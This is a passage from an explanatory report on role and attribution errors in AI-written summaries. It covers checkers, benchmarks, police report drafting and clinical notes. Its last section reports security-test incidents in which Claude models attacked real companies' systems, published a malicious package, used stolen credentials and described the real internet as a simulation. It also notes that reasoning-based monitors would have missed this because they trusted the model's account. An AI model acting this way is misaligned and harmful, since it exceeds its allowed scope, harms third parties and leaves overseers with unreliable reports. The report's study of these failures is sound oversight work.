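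ROUGE, a standard score for machine-written summaries, works in much the same way, but it usually compares a summary with one written by a person. *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* points out that replacing a single word can make a summary false while hardly changing its score on the version of ROUGE that counts single words. Denning and colleagues' results showed that checkers based on sentence similarity have the same weakness.

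### Comparing events instead of words

An entailment checker is a model trained to estimate whether one text supports another. For a passage from the source and a sentence from the retelling, it gives the probability that the passage entails the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. "Ruiz warned Hale" doesn't strictly contradict "Hale warned Ruiz", because they could have warned each other. The checker therefore has to reject every sentence the source doesn't support, not only those the source contradicts.

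Many entailment checkers compare sentences one pair at a time, so they can miss evidence spread across several sentences. For example, "He ran the script anyway" supports "Hale ran the script" only together with an earlier sentence that shows who "he" is. In *Where did you get that?*, B, Conroy and colleagues (2025) found that SummaC, a checker of this type, consistently scored sentences copied from the source higher than freely written summaries. They think this is because a freely written sentence often draws on several source sentences, none of which fully supports it alone.

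Another method is to answer the same question from both texts and compare the answers. In one common design, a program picks a phrase from the retelling, such as "Hale", and writes a question with that answer, such as "Who warned Ruiz?" A model then looks for the answer in the source. If it finds a different answer or none, the program flags the sentence. *FACTIFY-5WQA* (2023) maps the roles in a claim to who, what, when, where and why, and bases its questions on them.

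The program could also turn "Hale warned Ruiz about the script" into "What did Hale warn Ruiz about?" A model reading the source would probably answer "the script", so the two answers would match and the swap would go unnoticed. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) lists among the method's weaknesses that a question written from a false summary can contain the same error. Asking "Who warned whom?" avoids the problem because it names neither party.

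The most direct method extracts the events from each text and compares them. *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023) presents SRLScore, which labels the roles in each sentence to turn the source and summary into lists of facts, then scores the summary by comparing the lists. If the labels are right, "Ruiz warned Hale" and "Hale was warned by Ruiz" produce the same record, so the correct passive no longer loses points. On English summaries, SRLScore agreed with human judgments about as well as the leading methods of its time.

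Such a score can look decent even when the actor is wrong. If act, actor and target count equally, "Ruiz ran the script" gets two points out of three against a source in which Hale ran it. A checker for these errors should therefore fail any record with a wrong actor. It also has to work out who pronouns such as "he" refer to. SRLScore has an optional step for this, but its developers found that the improvement was mostly not worth the extra computation.

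### Testing whether a model prefers the true version

Unlike the methods above, which check a finished summary, FacEval tests the model that writes the summaries. Wang and colleagues introduced it in the same study that counted errors in chat summaries. A program finds the speakers' names in a chat and swaps them in a correct summary. It then computes the probability the model assigns to each version, given the chat. A model that has kept track of the speakers should assign the swapped version a lower probability.

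For a chat *D* and a summary *S* made up of *L* tokens, y₁ to y_L, the score is:

GS(S | D) = (1 / L^α) · Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, D)

The exponent α adjusts for length. Wang and colleagues set it to 1, which makes the score the average log probability per token. Suppose a model gives the words of "Ruiz warned Hale" probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95, and those of "Hale warned Ruiz" 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The scores are about −0.22 and −0.67, so the true version scores higher.

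The model's overall result is the share of such comparisons that the correct version wins. With *K* chats, each with *M* correct summaries and *N* faulty ones (marked with a hat), it is:

FS = (1 / K) · Σᵢ (1 / MN) · Σₘ Σₙ [GS(Sₘ | Dᵢ) > GS(Ŝₙ | Dᵢ)]

The square brackets equal 1 when the comparison inside them is true and 0 otherwise.

The larger version of BART preferred the correct summary in 84% of the comparisons with swapped speakers, and the smallest model, a version of T5, did so in 70%. A larger T5 scored 80% on swapped speakers, compared with 85% on wrong dates, 87% on added or missing negations and 88% on swapped pronouns. It did worst on wrong numbers, at 68%, but the test had only 98 summaries with a wrong number, compared with 2,100 with swapped speakers.

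To validate FacEval, Wang and colleagues trained models on chats with varying amounts of corruption and checked whether its scores ranked the models correctly. The rankings were almost perfect, but the researchers had corrupted the chats with the same kinds of swaps that FacEval uses, which probably helped. When the models differed only in how much training data they had, BERTScore, a general measure of similarity to a human-written summary, ranked them slightly better on average than FacEval did.

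FacEval can help someone choose a model, but it can't find the error in a particular summary. It also needs the probabilities a model assigns to text it didn't write, which many commercial services don't provide.

### Test sets with deliberate errors

To compare checkers, researchers need summaries whose errors they know. For *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers make the smallest possible changes to news summaries, each introducing exactly one error. This produced 889 pairs of an original and a faulty summary. The error type closest to a who-did-what error is a wrong participant taken from the source article, though this type also includes some wrong amounts.

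The table shows how often five checkers gave the faulty summary a lower score than a sound one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Checker | Method | Wrong participant from outside the source, against its own original | Wrong participant from the source, against its own original | Wrong participant from the source, against any original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Word overlap | 87% | 61% | 51% |
| ROUGE-2 | Overlap of word pairs | 86% | 66% | 53% |
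| DAE | Entailment, one grammatical link at a time | 94% | 88% | 70% |
| QAFactEval | Questions and answers | 90% | 91% | 78% |
| BARTScore | Probability of the summary under BART | 97% | 93% | 64% |

The two overlap scores became much less reliable when the wrong participant came from the source, as the example with Ruiz and Hale would predict. BARTScore was best at picking the faulty version from a pair. But someone checking a real summary has no correct version to compare it with, so the last column is more relevant. BARTScore did much worse than QAFactEval in that column.

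Programs can also produce many faulty sentences for training checkers. *AMRFACT* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) converted correct summary sentences into graphs of their meaning, which record the actor and target of each act but leave out most of the grammar. A program then changed the graphs, for example by swapping an actor with a target, replacing a name or reversing a cause, and a model turned each altered graph back into a sentence. The team used about 14,000 correct and faulty examples to train a checker based on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT.

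This checker reached a balanced accuracy of 72.3% on one collection of news summaries and 64.1% on another, both tests using real errors by summarization models of BART's generation. Reversed causes and time orders made up under 4% of the faulty training examples, but removing them lowered accuracy on the first collection to 65.0%. Removing entity errors, which include role swaps, lowered it only to 70.8%, a drop within the margin of error. The test summaries may have contained few role swaps, or the other training examples may have taught the checker enough to detect them.

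InFi-Check, a more recent test set from January 2026, contains three kinds of error that matter for who did what: swapped participants, sentences merged so that one person does everything, and reversed causes. Bai and colleagues had language models insert the errors and checked 519 examples by hand. Judges had to name the exact category of each error. The figures below are the percentages they answered correctly without being shown an example first.

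| Judge | Entity error | Coreference error (includes merged sentences) | Discourse link error (reversed causes and time orders) | Text without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76 | 50 | 3 | 85 |
| o3 | 62 | 44 | 0 | 80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 38 | 27 | 54 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 42 | 17 | 41 |
| InFi-Checker, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 90 | 95 | 87 | 89 |

The general models may have noticed more reversed causes than their low scores suggest, because a judge that noticed one but called it a predicate error got no credit. Human annotators also disagree about such labels. After seeing one example, GPT-4o rose from 50% to 75% on coreference errors, which suggests that it had partly misunderstood the category. The samples are also small, with percentages consistent with 21 entity errors and 30 link errors. GPT-5's 41% on text without errors is a clearer failure, because the model reported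 errors in most of the correct texts.

### Why made-up errors can mislead

InFi-Checker, which Bai and colleagues trained on errors made by the same process, would probably be less accurate in practice than in the table. Its two versions averaged 91% and 92% accuracy across all categories, but only about 81% when a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, inserted the errors. On the real errors in FRANK, the better version scored 77%, while GPT-5 scored 76.5% with no special training. The FRANK scores use a different calculation, so the drop from 81% to 77% is only a rough guide.

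Errors made by a fixed procedure are easier to recognize for a checker trained on thousands of them. They may also be less plausible than a model's own errors, which tend to fit the context. For example, a program that swaps participants at random could write that 1,200 records deleted the script. Inserted failures in the logs of AI agents were likewise much easier to find than natural ones.

But made-up errors can also be harder to detect than real ones, as they were in *BUMP*. Most checkers scored between 50% and 70% at separating faulty from sound summaries, compared with 70% to 84% on a similar set of model-written summaries. Ma and colleagues had asked for one small change in a summary, whereas a faulty summary by a model may contain several errors, and a checker needs to detect only one of them. Because the difficulty of made-up errors depends on how they were made, testing a checker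 on them can't replace testing it on real ones.

### Language models as judges

Ramnath and colleagues tested judges on errors that Llama 3.3 made on its own when summarizing chats with an AI assistant. For each kind of error, they gave the judge a definition and examples and had it check the summary sentence by sentence. They ran each judge five times and combined the answers. The table shows each judge's balanced accuracy for whole summaries.

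| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker misattribution | 70.8% | 72.9% | 69.7% | 58.7% |
| Turns in the wrong order | 78.4% | 73.4% | 72.7% | 54.4% |
| Wrong items linked | 68.8% | 54.1% | 53.0% | 57.5% |
| Changed meaning | 55.0% | 51.6% | 51.9% | 47.8% |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were hardly better at finding speaker misattributions than Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024. All these models are at least a year old, so current models may do better. The researchers also did little to improve the instructions they gave the models, and they didn't check whether a model had flagged a sentence for the right reason.

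A balanced accuracy of about 70% is of limited use when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 summary sentences credit a remark to the wrong speaker, and a judge is right about 70% of the faulty sentences and 70% of the correct ones. It will catch 35 errors and miss 15, but it will also flag 285 correct sentences, so only about one flag in nine will point to a real error. The judge could help someone decide which sentences to check first, but it couldn't correct the summaries by itself.

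The wording of the request also affects what a judge finds. Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked four leading models of 2024 to describe every unsupported statement in short news summaries. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found about two-thirds of the errors, and about two-thirds of the errors it reported were real. The models missed more faulty summaries when asked only whether a summary was consistent with its source. Asking a judge to list each act whose actor differs from the source may therefore work better than asking "Is this summary accurate?", though the study didn't test that request.

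The models also did better when they could reason freely than when they had to split the summary into small facts and check each one. The four models' average F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real, was 0.60 with free reasoning and 0.55 with fact-by-fact checking.

Splitting can also hide what is wrong. In one example, police investigate Philips, which sells its products on Amazon, and clear it to keep operating. The summary says the police ordered Amazon to stop operating. A short description of each error would show whether the company, the order or the police is wrong, which a checker that marks the whole statement as false doesn't do.

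### What human checkers miss

People also overlook these errors, even when they read carefully and agree with one another. For *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had GPT and Claude models write 96 summaries of short stories from Reddit. The stories averaged under 800 words, so a checker could easily read the whole source. Three experienced freelancers judged every sentence of every summary, and a summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them objected to the same sentence.

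The freelancers agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.85, high enough to count as proof of good labels in many studies. They flagged 35 summaries. Three of the researchers then labeled the summaries independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. In a separate check, GPT-4 suggested possible errors for new freelancers to accept or reject. After reviewing the combined results, the team found 60 unfaithful summaries. The standard method of labeling by freelancers had missed 25 of them, often with errors that were obvious once pointed out.

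Some of the missed errors were about who did what. In one story, a man turns down a goddess, and his husband tells her, "Get lost, Karen". In the summary, the first man both rejects and insults her. Only the freelancers who saw GPT-4's suggestions caught this error. In another story, the narrator, Jane, throws tracking devices out of a car window, but the summary says she forces Margot to do it. Two of the three methods missed the error.

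The errors that every reader caught tended to be about the main events, while those that were harder to catch were often about smaller details. A role swap can be easy to miss because the sentence still has the right people and the right act. Three readers can agree closely on which errors they find and still all miss the same swap.

The results depend heavily on who checks the summaries. When asked only whether each summary was faithful, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk approved 97% of them, the freelancers 64% and the researchers 45%. But the researchers initially agreed on only 46% of the labels, and their final list missed 11 of the summaries that the freelancers had flagged.

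Subbiah and colleagues recommend combining several methods and groups of checkers. Suggestions from a model help people find more errors but also lead them to accept errors that don't exist, so somebody has to review the results. Peisakhovsky and colleagues also used a model to suggest errors, in 500 summaries that earlier annotators had passed as correct, and confirmed errors in 128 of them.

Meeting participants can spot these errors more easily than outside checkers because they know what they said. In the meeting system by He and colleagues, a model writes one short sentence about each speaker, using only the words under that speaker's label. If the sentence about Hale describes something Ruiz said, either of them can spot the wrong label without rereading the transcript.

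### Writing retellings that are easier to get right

Few studies have measured whether a way of writing prevents who-did-what errors. The best figures are for a method that limits how freely a model can rewrite its source. B and colleagues compared two ways of summarizing with GPT-3.5. In one, the model summarized the source directly. In the other, a program first copied out the most important sentences, and the model only rewrote them as a readable paragraph.

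The researchers then matched each summary sentence with the three most similar source sentences. Human annotators judged whether these supported or contradicted it.

| Texts and annotators | Contradictions, direct summary | Contradictions, rewritten extract |
|---|---|---|
| News, analysts | 13.3% | 5.6% |
| Cybersecurity reports, analysts | 14.4% | 7.8% |
| Cybersecurity reports, security experts | 10.0% | 8.9% |
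| Posts and news about disasters, analysts | 8.9% | 8.9% |

Rewritten extracts did better in three rows and the same in the fourth. But each percentage comes from three people's judgments of only 30 sentences, so the first row compares 12 judgments with 5. Many of the contradictions were false alarms, often because the program had linked a correct summary sentence to a source sentence about a different time or a related topic. In the news summaries, the team found only two cases where the model had made something up, one with each method. In the direct summary, one of four alleged masterminds of a terrorist attack became "the" mastermind.

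The clearer benefit was that readers could trace the rewritten extracts to their sources more easily in all three collections of texts. Linking every sentence to its source line is worthwhile for the same reason, though a link doesn't guarantee that the sentence is true. A program that picks the most similar source sentence could easily link "Hale warned Ruiz" to "Ruiz warned Hale", but a reader who compares the names in the two sentences can see the swap.

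Citing evidence also helps automatic checkers. InFi-Checker's average accuracy fell from 91% to 70% when Bai and colleagues trained it without requiring it to quote the relevant source sentences. The result doesn't show that a model makes fewer errors when it has to cite its source as it writes.

#### A table before the prose

Before writing, a model could fill in a table of acts, actors and targets, with a source line for each row. This method is plausible but largely untested for retellings. A missing actor would show up as an empty cell, and a person can check a table faster than prose. GPT-4o labeled roles much more accurately when it handled all the participants in an event together, which is a reason to fill in each row all at once.

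In the tests on causes, GPT-4o's own ordering of the events no longer helped when the model was also given the story. If retellings work the same way, a model that writes with both the table and the source in its context may not use the table. Writing the prose from the corrected table alone might avoid this, but it would leave out anything the table doesn't record.

#### Names instead of pronouns

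Repeating names should also help, although none of these studies measured its effect. In "Ruiz warned Hale before he ran the script", the reader has to work out who "he" is, and so does any model that later summarizes the summary. "Ruiz warned Hale before Hale ran the script" is clumsier but clear. Repeating the name also makes mistakes easier to find, because a sentence with the wrong name is plainly false, while one with an ambiguous pronoun may be neither true nor false. Short sentences that each describe one act should help for the same reasons, and models also read them more reliably than sentences that combine several acts.

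A model told to replace every pronoun with a name still has to choose the right name. If it chooses the wrong one, it could turn a harmless ambiguity into a false statement about who did what.

#### Reported speech as speech

Writing "Hale said he had made a backup" instead of "Hale made a backup" avoids viewpoint distortion. This requires only the transcript, but it can't correct a wrong speaker label.

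Nobody seems to have measured how many errors an instruction to keep "said" would prevent, but an automatic check for lost attributions looks promising. GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 87% when deciding whether a single summary sentence presented a speaker's claim as fact, compared with 70% for spotting the wrong speaker. A second pass could therefore restore many missing uses of "said", but a person would still need to check the speakers' names.

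## What the errors do to incident reports and oversight records

Managers use incident reports to decide whom to discipline and what to repair, prosecutors to decide whom to charge, doctors to choose a treatment, and insurers to decide whom to compensate. Most of these readers didn't witness the incident, and they rarely check the source unless something in the report looks odd.

Here is what managers might do with three versions of the running incident:

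| Record | Whom they correct | What they change | What could expose the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz warned Hale, Hale ran the script, and it deleted 1,200 records. | Hale, for ignoring a warning | Contractors now need the operator's approval to run a script | No error |
| The same, but with 12,000 records | Hale, perhaps more harshly | The same rule, plus a search for 10,800 records that nobody lost | Comparing the database with a backup |
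| Hale warned Ruiz, and Ruiz ran the script. | Ruiz, who tried to prevent the loss | Operators lose access, and contractors keep it | The original log, or an objection from Ruiz |

The last version contains a role swap and the misattributed act that the swap makes likely. The wrong number wastes time and money, but the right person is still blamed, and anyone can check the number by recounting the records. After the swap, the company punishes the wrong person and leaves the real weakness in place. The swap can't be checked against the damaged database, because nothing in it shows who warned whom.

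The harm an error does depends on whether someone bases a decision on it, so role errors aren't always worse than other kinds. A tenfold error in a drug dose can kill, while confusing which of two colleagues opened a meeting seldom matters.

### Small error rates in long records

Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of getting any single attribution wrong, and a report contains 60 attributions. Both figures are illustrative. If the errors are independent, the formula used earlier for the sentences of a summary puts the chance of at least one at

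1 − 0.995⁶⁰ ≈ 26%

The same calculation with other illustrative inputs gives:

| Chance of error per attribution | 10 attributions | 60 attributions | 300 attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 26% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 26% | 78% |
| 2% | 18% | 70% | Over 99% |

If each report contains 60 attributions, a model could get only about one attribution in 6,000 wrong and still keep 99% of reports free of such errors. A reviewer who caught half the errors would lower the share of reports with at least one error from 26% to about 14%.

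Errors tend to cluster, which reduces the number of reports affected. If they always came in threes, the same 0.5% error rate would affect only about 10% of the reports, though each of those would be worse. Also, few attributions matter to the outcome. If only five of the 60 do, the chance that at least one of those five is wrong is about 2.5%. But an office that handles 10,000 such reports a year would still have about 250 with an error that matters.

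### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, sells a program called Draft One that writes the first draft of an officer's report. EFF, a digital-rights group, examined it in July 2025 using public records and Axon's manuals. A variant of ChatGPT writes the draft from the audio of the encounter, without using the video, and leaves bracketed gaps for the officer to fill in. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that they have reviewed it, and pastes the text into the department's system.

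Without the video, the model has people's words but not their movements. If somebody shouts "Let go of me", the recording may not reveal who was holding whom. If the draft names the two parties anyway, it contains a guess about a fact that a court may have to decide. EFF also asks what the program does when a suspect says "yeah" only to show that they are listening. The model could turn it into an admission, as with Hale's "yeah" about the backup.

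Few documented errors are available, and most don't involve swapped roles. In a September 2024 memo to police chiefs, Daniel Clark, a senior prosecutor in King County, which includes Seattle, wrote that his office had seen an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who was never at the scene. The technology news site GeekWire published the memo. Clark didn't say what the officer did in the report, so the error could be a misattributed act or just a wrong name.

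A more famous case comes from Heber City, Utah, where a draft report stated that an officer had turned into a frog. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), a police sergeant explained that the software had picked up *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. The draft apparently attributed an event in the film to the officer. That error is obvious, but if a crime drama had been playing, the draft could have included a plausible threat that nobody in the room had made.

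Officers seem to catch wrong names and addresses more easily than errors in who did what. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) quotes an officer in Indiana on Form One, a simpler Axon product that fills in details such as names and addresses. He said a form that used to take him 30 seconds now took three minutes because of all the corrections. He was able to make those corrections, but an officer checking a fluent account of an argument between four people has to remember who said what.

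#### Why the speaker matters in court

In *AI-Generated Police Reports*, a briefing for American prosecutors, Green (2025) warns about errors in small details that decide whether a search was legal. In one of her hypothetical cases, a car's owner refuses to let the police search it, and a passenger advises the owner to agree. If the report attributes the passenger's words to the owner, a court could wrongly find that the owner consented voluntarily. This speaker misattribution could occur even if every quoted word were accurate.

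Green gives a second example in which nobody's role changes. An officer sees drugs lying on top of a glove compartment, but the report puts them inside it. That could make a lawful search look unlawful, so a wrong place can matter as much as a wrong speaker. Green calls such errors common in AI-generated text but doesn't count them.

The closest thing to a count of these errors is a November 2026 test of AI systems that analyze video as well as sound. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) gave four systems 27 published recordings from British police body cameras, 118 minutes in all. Each system had to list the events, transcribe the speech, and label every remark as coming from an officer, a member of the public or someone else.

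| System | Words wrong | Remarks without the right speaker | Events without support in the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and Husain's own | 5.7% | 27.7% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.9% | 30.8% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 12.5% | 36.2% | 21.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 13.7% | 47.6% | 29.5% |

The systems transcribed words much more accurately than they assigned remarks to speakers. The two columns have different units, though, and a remark that a system missed also counts as having the wrong speaker. On the other hand, the three labels are so broad that confusing one officer with another doesn't count as an error, although it would in a misconduct hearing.

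The systems also proposed who did each act and to whom, but the test has no separate score for that. Mustafa and Husain scored event detection only on the type of event and its timing, so a system could get full credit for detecting a struggle while swapping the officer and the member of the public. The last column might reflect some of these swaps, because the model that judged whether the recording supported an event also received the proposed actor and target.

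These figures probably overstate the errors in everyday use, because the recordings are mostly of serious, often loud incidents and nobody corrected the output. The figures also don't measure Draft One. But they are a reason not to assume that an officer's review is a formality. Mustafa and Husain point out that the errors harm each group differently: suspects could be blamed for someone else's threats, witnesses could be credited with statements they never made, and officers could be recorded as using force they never used.

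#### Which sentences did the officer write?

When a report contains an error, an investigator needs to know whether the officer or the software introduced it. Axon's Draft One makes this difficult because it doesn't store the original draft. An Axon manager quoted by EFF said this was "by design", because stored drafts would create more disclosure work for police and prosecutors. The logs show that an officer requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer changed. In January 2026, an Axon product page still advertised a record of each use "without storing the draft itself".

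Clark's memo describes a possible case in which an officer swears that a report is accurate, a defense lawyer proves part of it wrong, and the officer blames the AI but has no draft to back up the claim. The officer could then end up on a list of witnesses whom prosecutors consider unreliable. Clark's office therefore refuses any narrative written with AI. Axon replied in a statement to GeekWire that it had tuned the model to limit speculation and that an officer must edit and approve every report.

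Another Axon employee defended the deletion by saying that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to keep every draft. As EFF argues, the comparison is weak because a word processor doesn't compose the sentences. Draft One writes part of the report, and deleting its draft removes the evidence of which parts came from the software and which from the officer.

Uncertainty about whether AI wrote parts of a police report can lead a court to release a suspect even when nobody has identified a mistake, as a case in Arizona shows. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) reports that a trooper arrested a man in October 2026 for driving drunk at over 100 miles an hour. The trooper's statement ended with a note that an AI tool called Truleo had helped to write it and that all the facts came from the officer. The court commissioner,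 Daniel Fenzel, couldn't tell whether AI had written the factual claims, in whole or in part. He ruled that he couldn't determine probable cause and released the man, who then missed his trial date. Later in November, the county's prosecutors warned police agencies about AI in their narratives, according to *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026).

The trooper had followed the disclosure rules. But a note at the end applies to the whole report, and Fenzel needed to know about particular statements.

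California's law comes closer to what he needed. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor whose article FlaglerLive, a Florida news site, reprinted in May 2026, compares it with the older rule in Utah:

| State | Does the report have to disclose AI use? | What else must the police keep? |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Yes | Ferguson mentions no further duty |
| California (SB 524, signed in October 2025) | Yes | The first AI draft for as long as the final report, plus a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on |

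A lawyer who has the first draft can see that the software wrote "the owner agreed to the search" and that the officer left it in. The lawyer still needs the recording to find out who agreed to the search.

Where no law requires disclosure, it also depends on police cooperation. Ferguson cites an investigation that found that police departments in Lafayette, Indiana, and Fort Collins, Colorado, had deliberately switched off the default notice. Lafayette police told EFF that they couldn't list the reports they had written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, which requires a notice, used a simple word search to find more than 3,000 such reports from about four months.

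#### The recording still exists

Defenders of AI drafts can fairly reply that a wrong attribution can always be corrected because the footage remains available. An officer who writes from memory leaves no such record of their thinking, and officers can also misremember who did what. An AI draft may also preserve remarks an officer would have forgotten. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists more accurate detail among the advantages supporters claim for AI transcription of calls and interviews.

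The same study raises the practical objection that an officer won't remember a whole conversation well enough to spot the mistakes, and that comparing the transcript with the recording takes a long time. Hertfordshire Constabulary, a British police force, tried a tool that transcribed calls and drafted reports, and has stopped using it.

Keeping the source makes it possible to correct an error, but someone still has to suspect the error and check. Mustafa and Husain describe a year-long trial in London in which 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours of video and reported that prosecutors and other investigators often couldn't view it. In the United States, more than 95% of cases end in plea bargains, according to Ferguson, so a lawyer may never check a report against its recording.

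No study here compares who-did-what errors in AI drafts with those in reports that officers wrote alone. Without that comparison, no one can show whether the software makes these errors more or less common. Meanwhile, a growing number of departments are using it, including in Michigan, according to ABC 10 News' *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026).

### Clinical notes

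Medicine has a direct comparison of model-written and human-written records, which policing lacks, though it doesn't single out errors in who did what. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) covers 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. For each stay, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new account of the patient's treatment from the doctors' notes. Twenty-two physicians then compared it with the account a doctor had written at the time, without knowing which was which.

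| Average per summary | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Invented content | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Potential for harm, from 0 to 7 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Reports written by people also contain errors, and the doctors in this comparison invented things about as often as the model did. But the model left out twice as much as the doctors, which contradicts the idea that AI drafts omit less. Omissions account for about four-fifths of the errors it made beyond the doctors' total. Newer models can read far more text at once and may do better.

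Naming the wrong actor, such as crediting a surgeon with a cardiologist's decision, would count as an inaccuracy, so the model averaged fewer than one such error per summary, and probably far fewer. On average, the reviewers rated errors in the AI and physician summaries as equally harmful. They gave the AI summaries a higher overall score for potential harm, perhaps because each contained more errors, but both scores were low. They judged that only one AI summary, and no physician summary, could cause permanent harm.

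Hospitals may most fear finding a correct fact in the wrong patient's file. *Clinical Agents Don't Care*, a 2025 preprint, tested whether AI agents would detect signs that a record might belong to another patient. The researchers gave each agent ten emergency-department records from one patient and told it to copy the diagnosis codes into the patient's file. In some batches, they had replaced one record's heading with another patient's, changed one digit of the patient's number, or altered the age. Agents could leave out a doubtful code or write "UNKNOWN" instead.

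GPT-4.1 flagged another patient's heading in only 17.4% of runs, and a smaller version of the model did so in 4.4%. GPT-5-chat never flagged one, although it gave no answer in 12.6% of cases. The agents almost never noticed the smaller changes. The researchers conclude that the main risk is "misbinding, not miscoding", meaning that the right code goes to the wrong patient.

That conclusion goes a little beyond the experiment. The researchers had planted the mismatch in the records, and the agents were following an instruction to copy. A one-digit difference could also be a typing error in the right patient's record. The test shows that an agent copying from a faulty record into a patient's file is a poor safeguard, but not that agents mix up patients on their own. The weakness matters because a clerk who saw a stranger's name on the page might well have stopped.

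### Records of what AI systems did

An oversight record is a summary, log or report that people use to check what an AI system did and who authorized it. Summaries are hard to avoid because there is so much material to review. After AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records for similar events. It found three cases in which Claude models had entered real companies' systems during security tests, and later found a fourth. The investigation shows how three kinds of record can mislead: the results of an AI system's search through transcripts, an agent's account of its own behavior, and the shortened history that an agent works from.

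#### Searching the transcripts

In its first search, Anthropic used an AI agent to look through about 141,000 test runs. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that this search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. One of them contained the fourth incident, which dated from January, months before the others. Staff came across these transcripts only while assembling files for METR, an outside evaluator.

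Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. No team of people could read 9.2 million transcripts, so the conclusion that there were only four depends heavily on a model's reading. The known failure was an omission rather than a misattribution, but a reviewing model that mistook an agent's harmful act for a test operator's would also leave an incident out of the final count.

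#### An agent's account of itself

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 was trying to break into a fictional company. It uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python programs, and 15 real systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) largely accepted this, stating that Claude "believed" the package library was part of the simulation. By September, Anthropic regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

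The July account was a case of viewpoint distortion, since the source supported only "Claude wrote that it was in a simulation". It mattered whether Claude believed what it wrote, because a sincere mistake points to a badly built test and a convenient excuse points to a problem with the model.

To check the model's account, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the original run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in only about 1% of its steps, called the evidence part of the simulation in 72%, and ignored the question in the rest. It also admitted possible harm more often when told that nobody would read the answer (27% of the time, compared with 13%).

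Anthropic found no proof that the model was knowingly dishonest, and concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward carrying on. Either way, the model's report was a poor guide to why it acted, although the log of its actions was accurate.

An AI monitor that treats an agent's description as fact will record an attack on a real company as a harmless exercise. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and look for reckless behavior. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Other safeguards, including ones that block actions as they happen, would have caught it.

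#### The shortened history

When a long session fills an agent's context, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step known as compaction. The agent then works from that summary. If the summary contains "the user approved the deletion" when the user had only asked about it, the agent no longer has the original exchange in its context to check against.

Mythos 5's session included almost 1,900 actions and two compactions. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just before the first compaction, the model acknowledged that they might in roughly 5% to 25% of its answers. The share fell almost to zero afterwards. After the second compaction, it jumped to about 40%, then settled near 30%.

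The outside world had not changed at either point, so the new summaries may well have changed what the model reported. But Anthropic doesn't analyze the wording of the summaries, and the effect concerned whether the target was real, not who had acted. Nobody seems to have published a confirmed case in which compaction itself introduced an approval that was never given. The invented approvals that Dwyer and others described arose within live sessions.

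Another Anthropic experiment suggests why a dropped instruction would matter. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the context, 40% when the reminder was three turns back, and never without it. A summary that omits a limit or who set it could have much the same effect as never setting one.

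The obvious remedy is to keep the full log outside the agent's context, where compaction can't alter it. Anthropic had such logs, which made the September corrections possible. Even so, the model's explanation was accepted too readily in the July account. The affected organizations that Anthropic reached in July hadn't noticed the break-ins on their own.

### One incident, several responsible parties

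The same incidents show how hard it is to retell divided responsibility in a sentence. Several parties did things without which the harm might not have happened:

| Party | What it did or failed to do |
|---|---|
| Irregular, the outside company that built the tests | Gave one fictional target a name that a real website already used, and ran an environment with an open internet connection |
| Anthropic | Told the models that they had no internet access, set no limits on where they could search, and didn't monitor the runs closely enough to notice |
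| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognized a real company's systems and kept attacking |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published the malicious package and used stolen credentials |
| An internal research model | Broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

No single party clearly caused the open connection. In July, Anthropic attributed it to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular and said neither had known about it.

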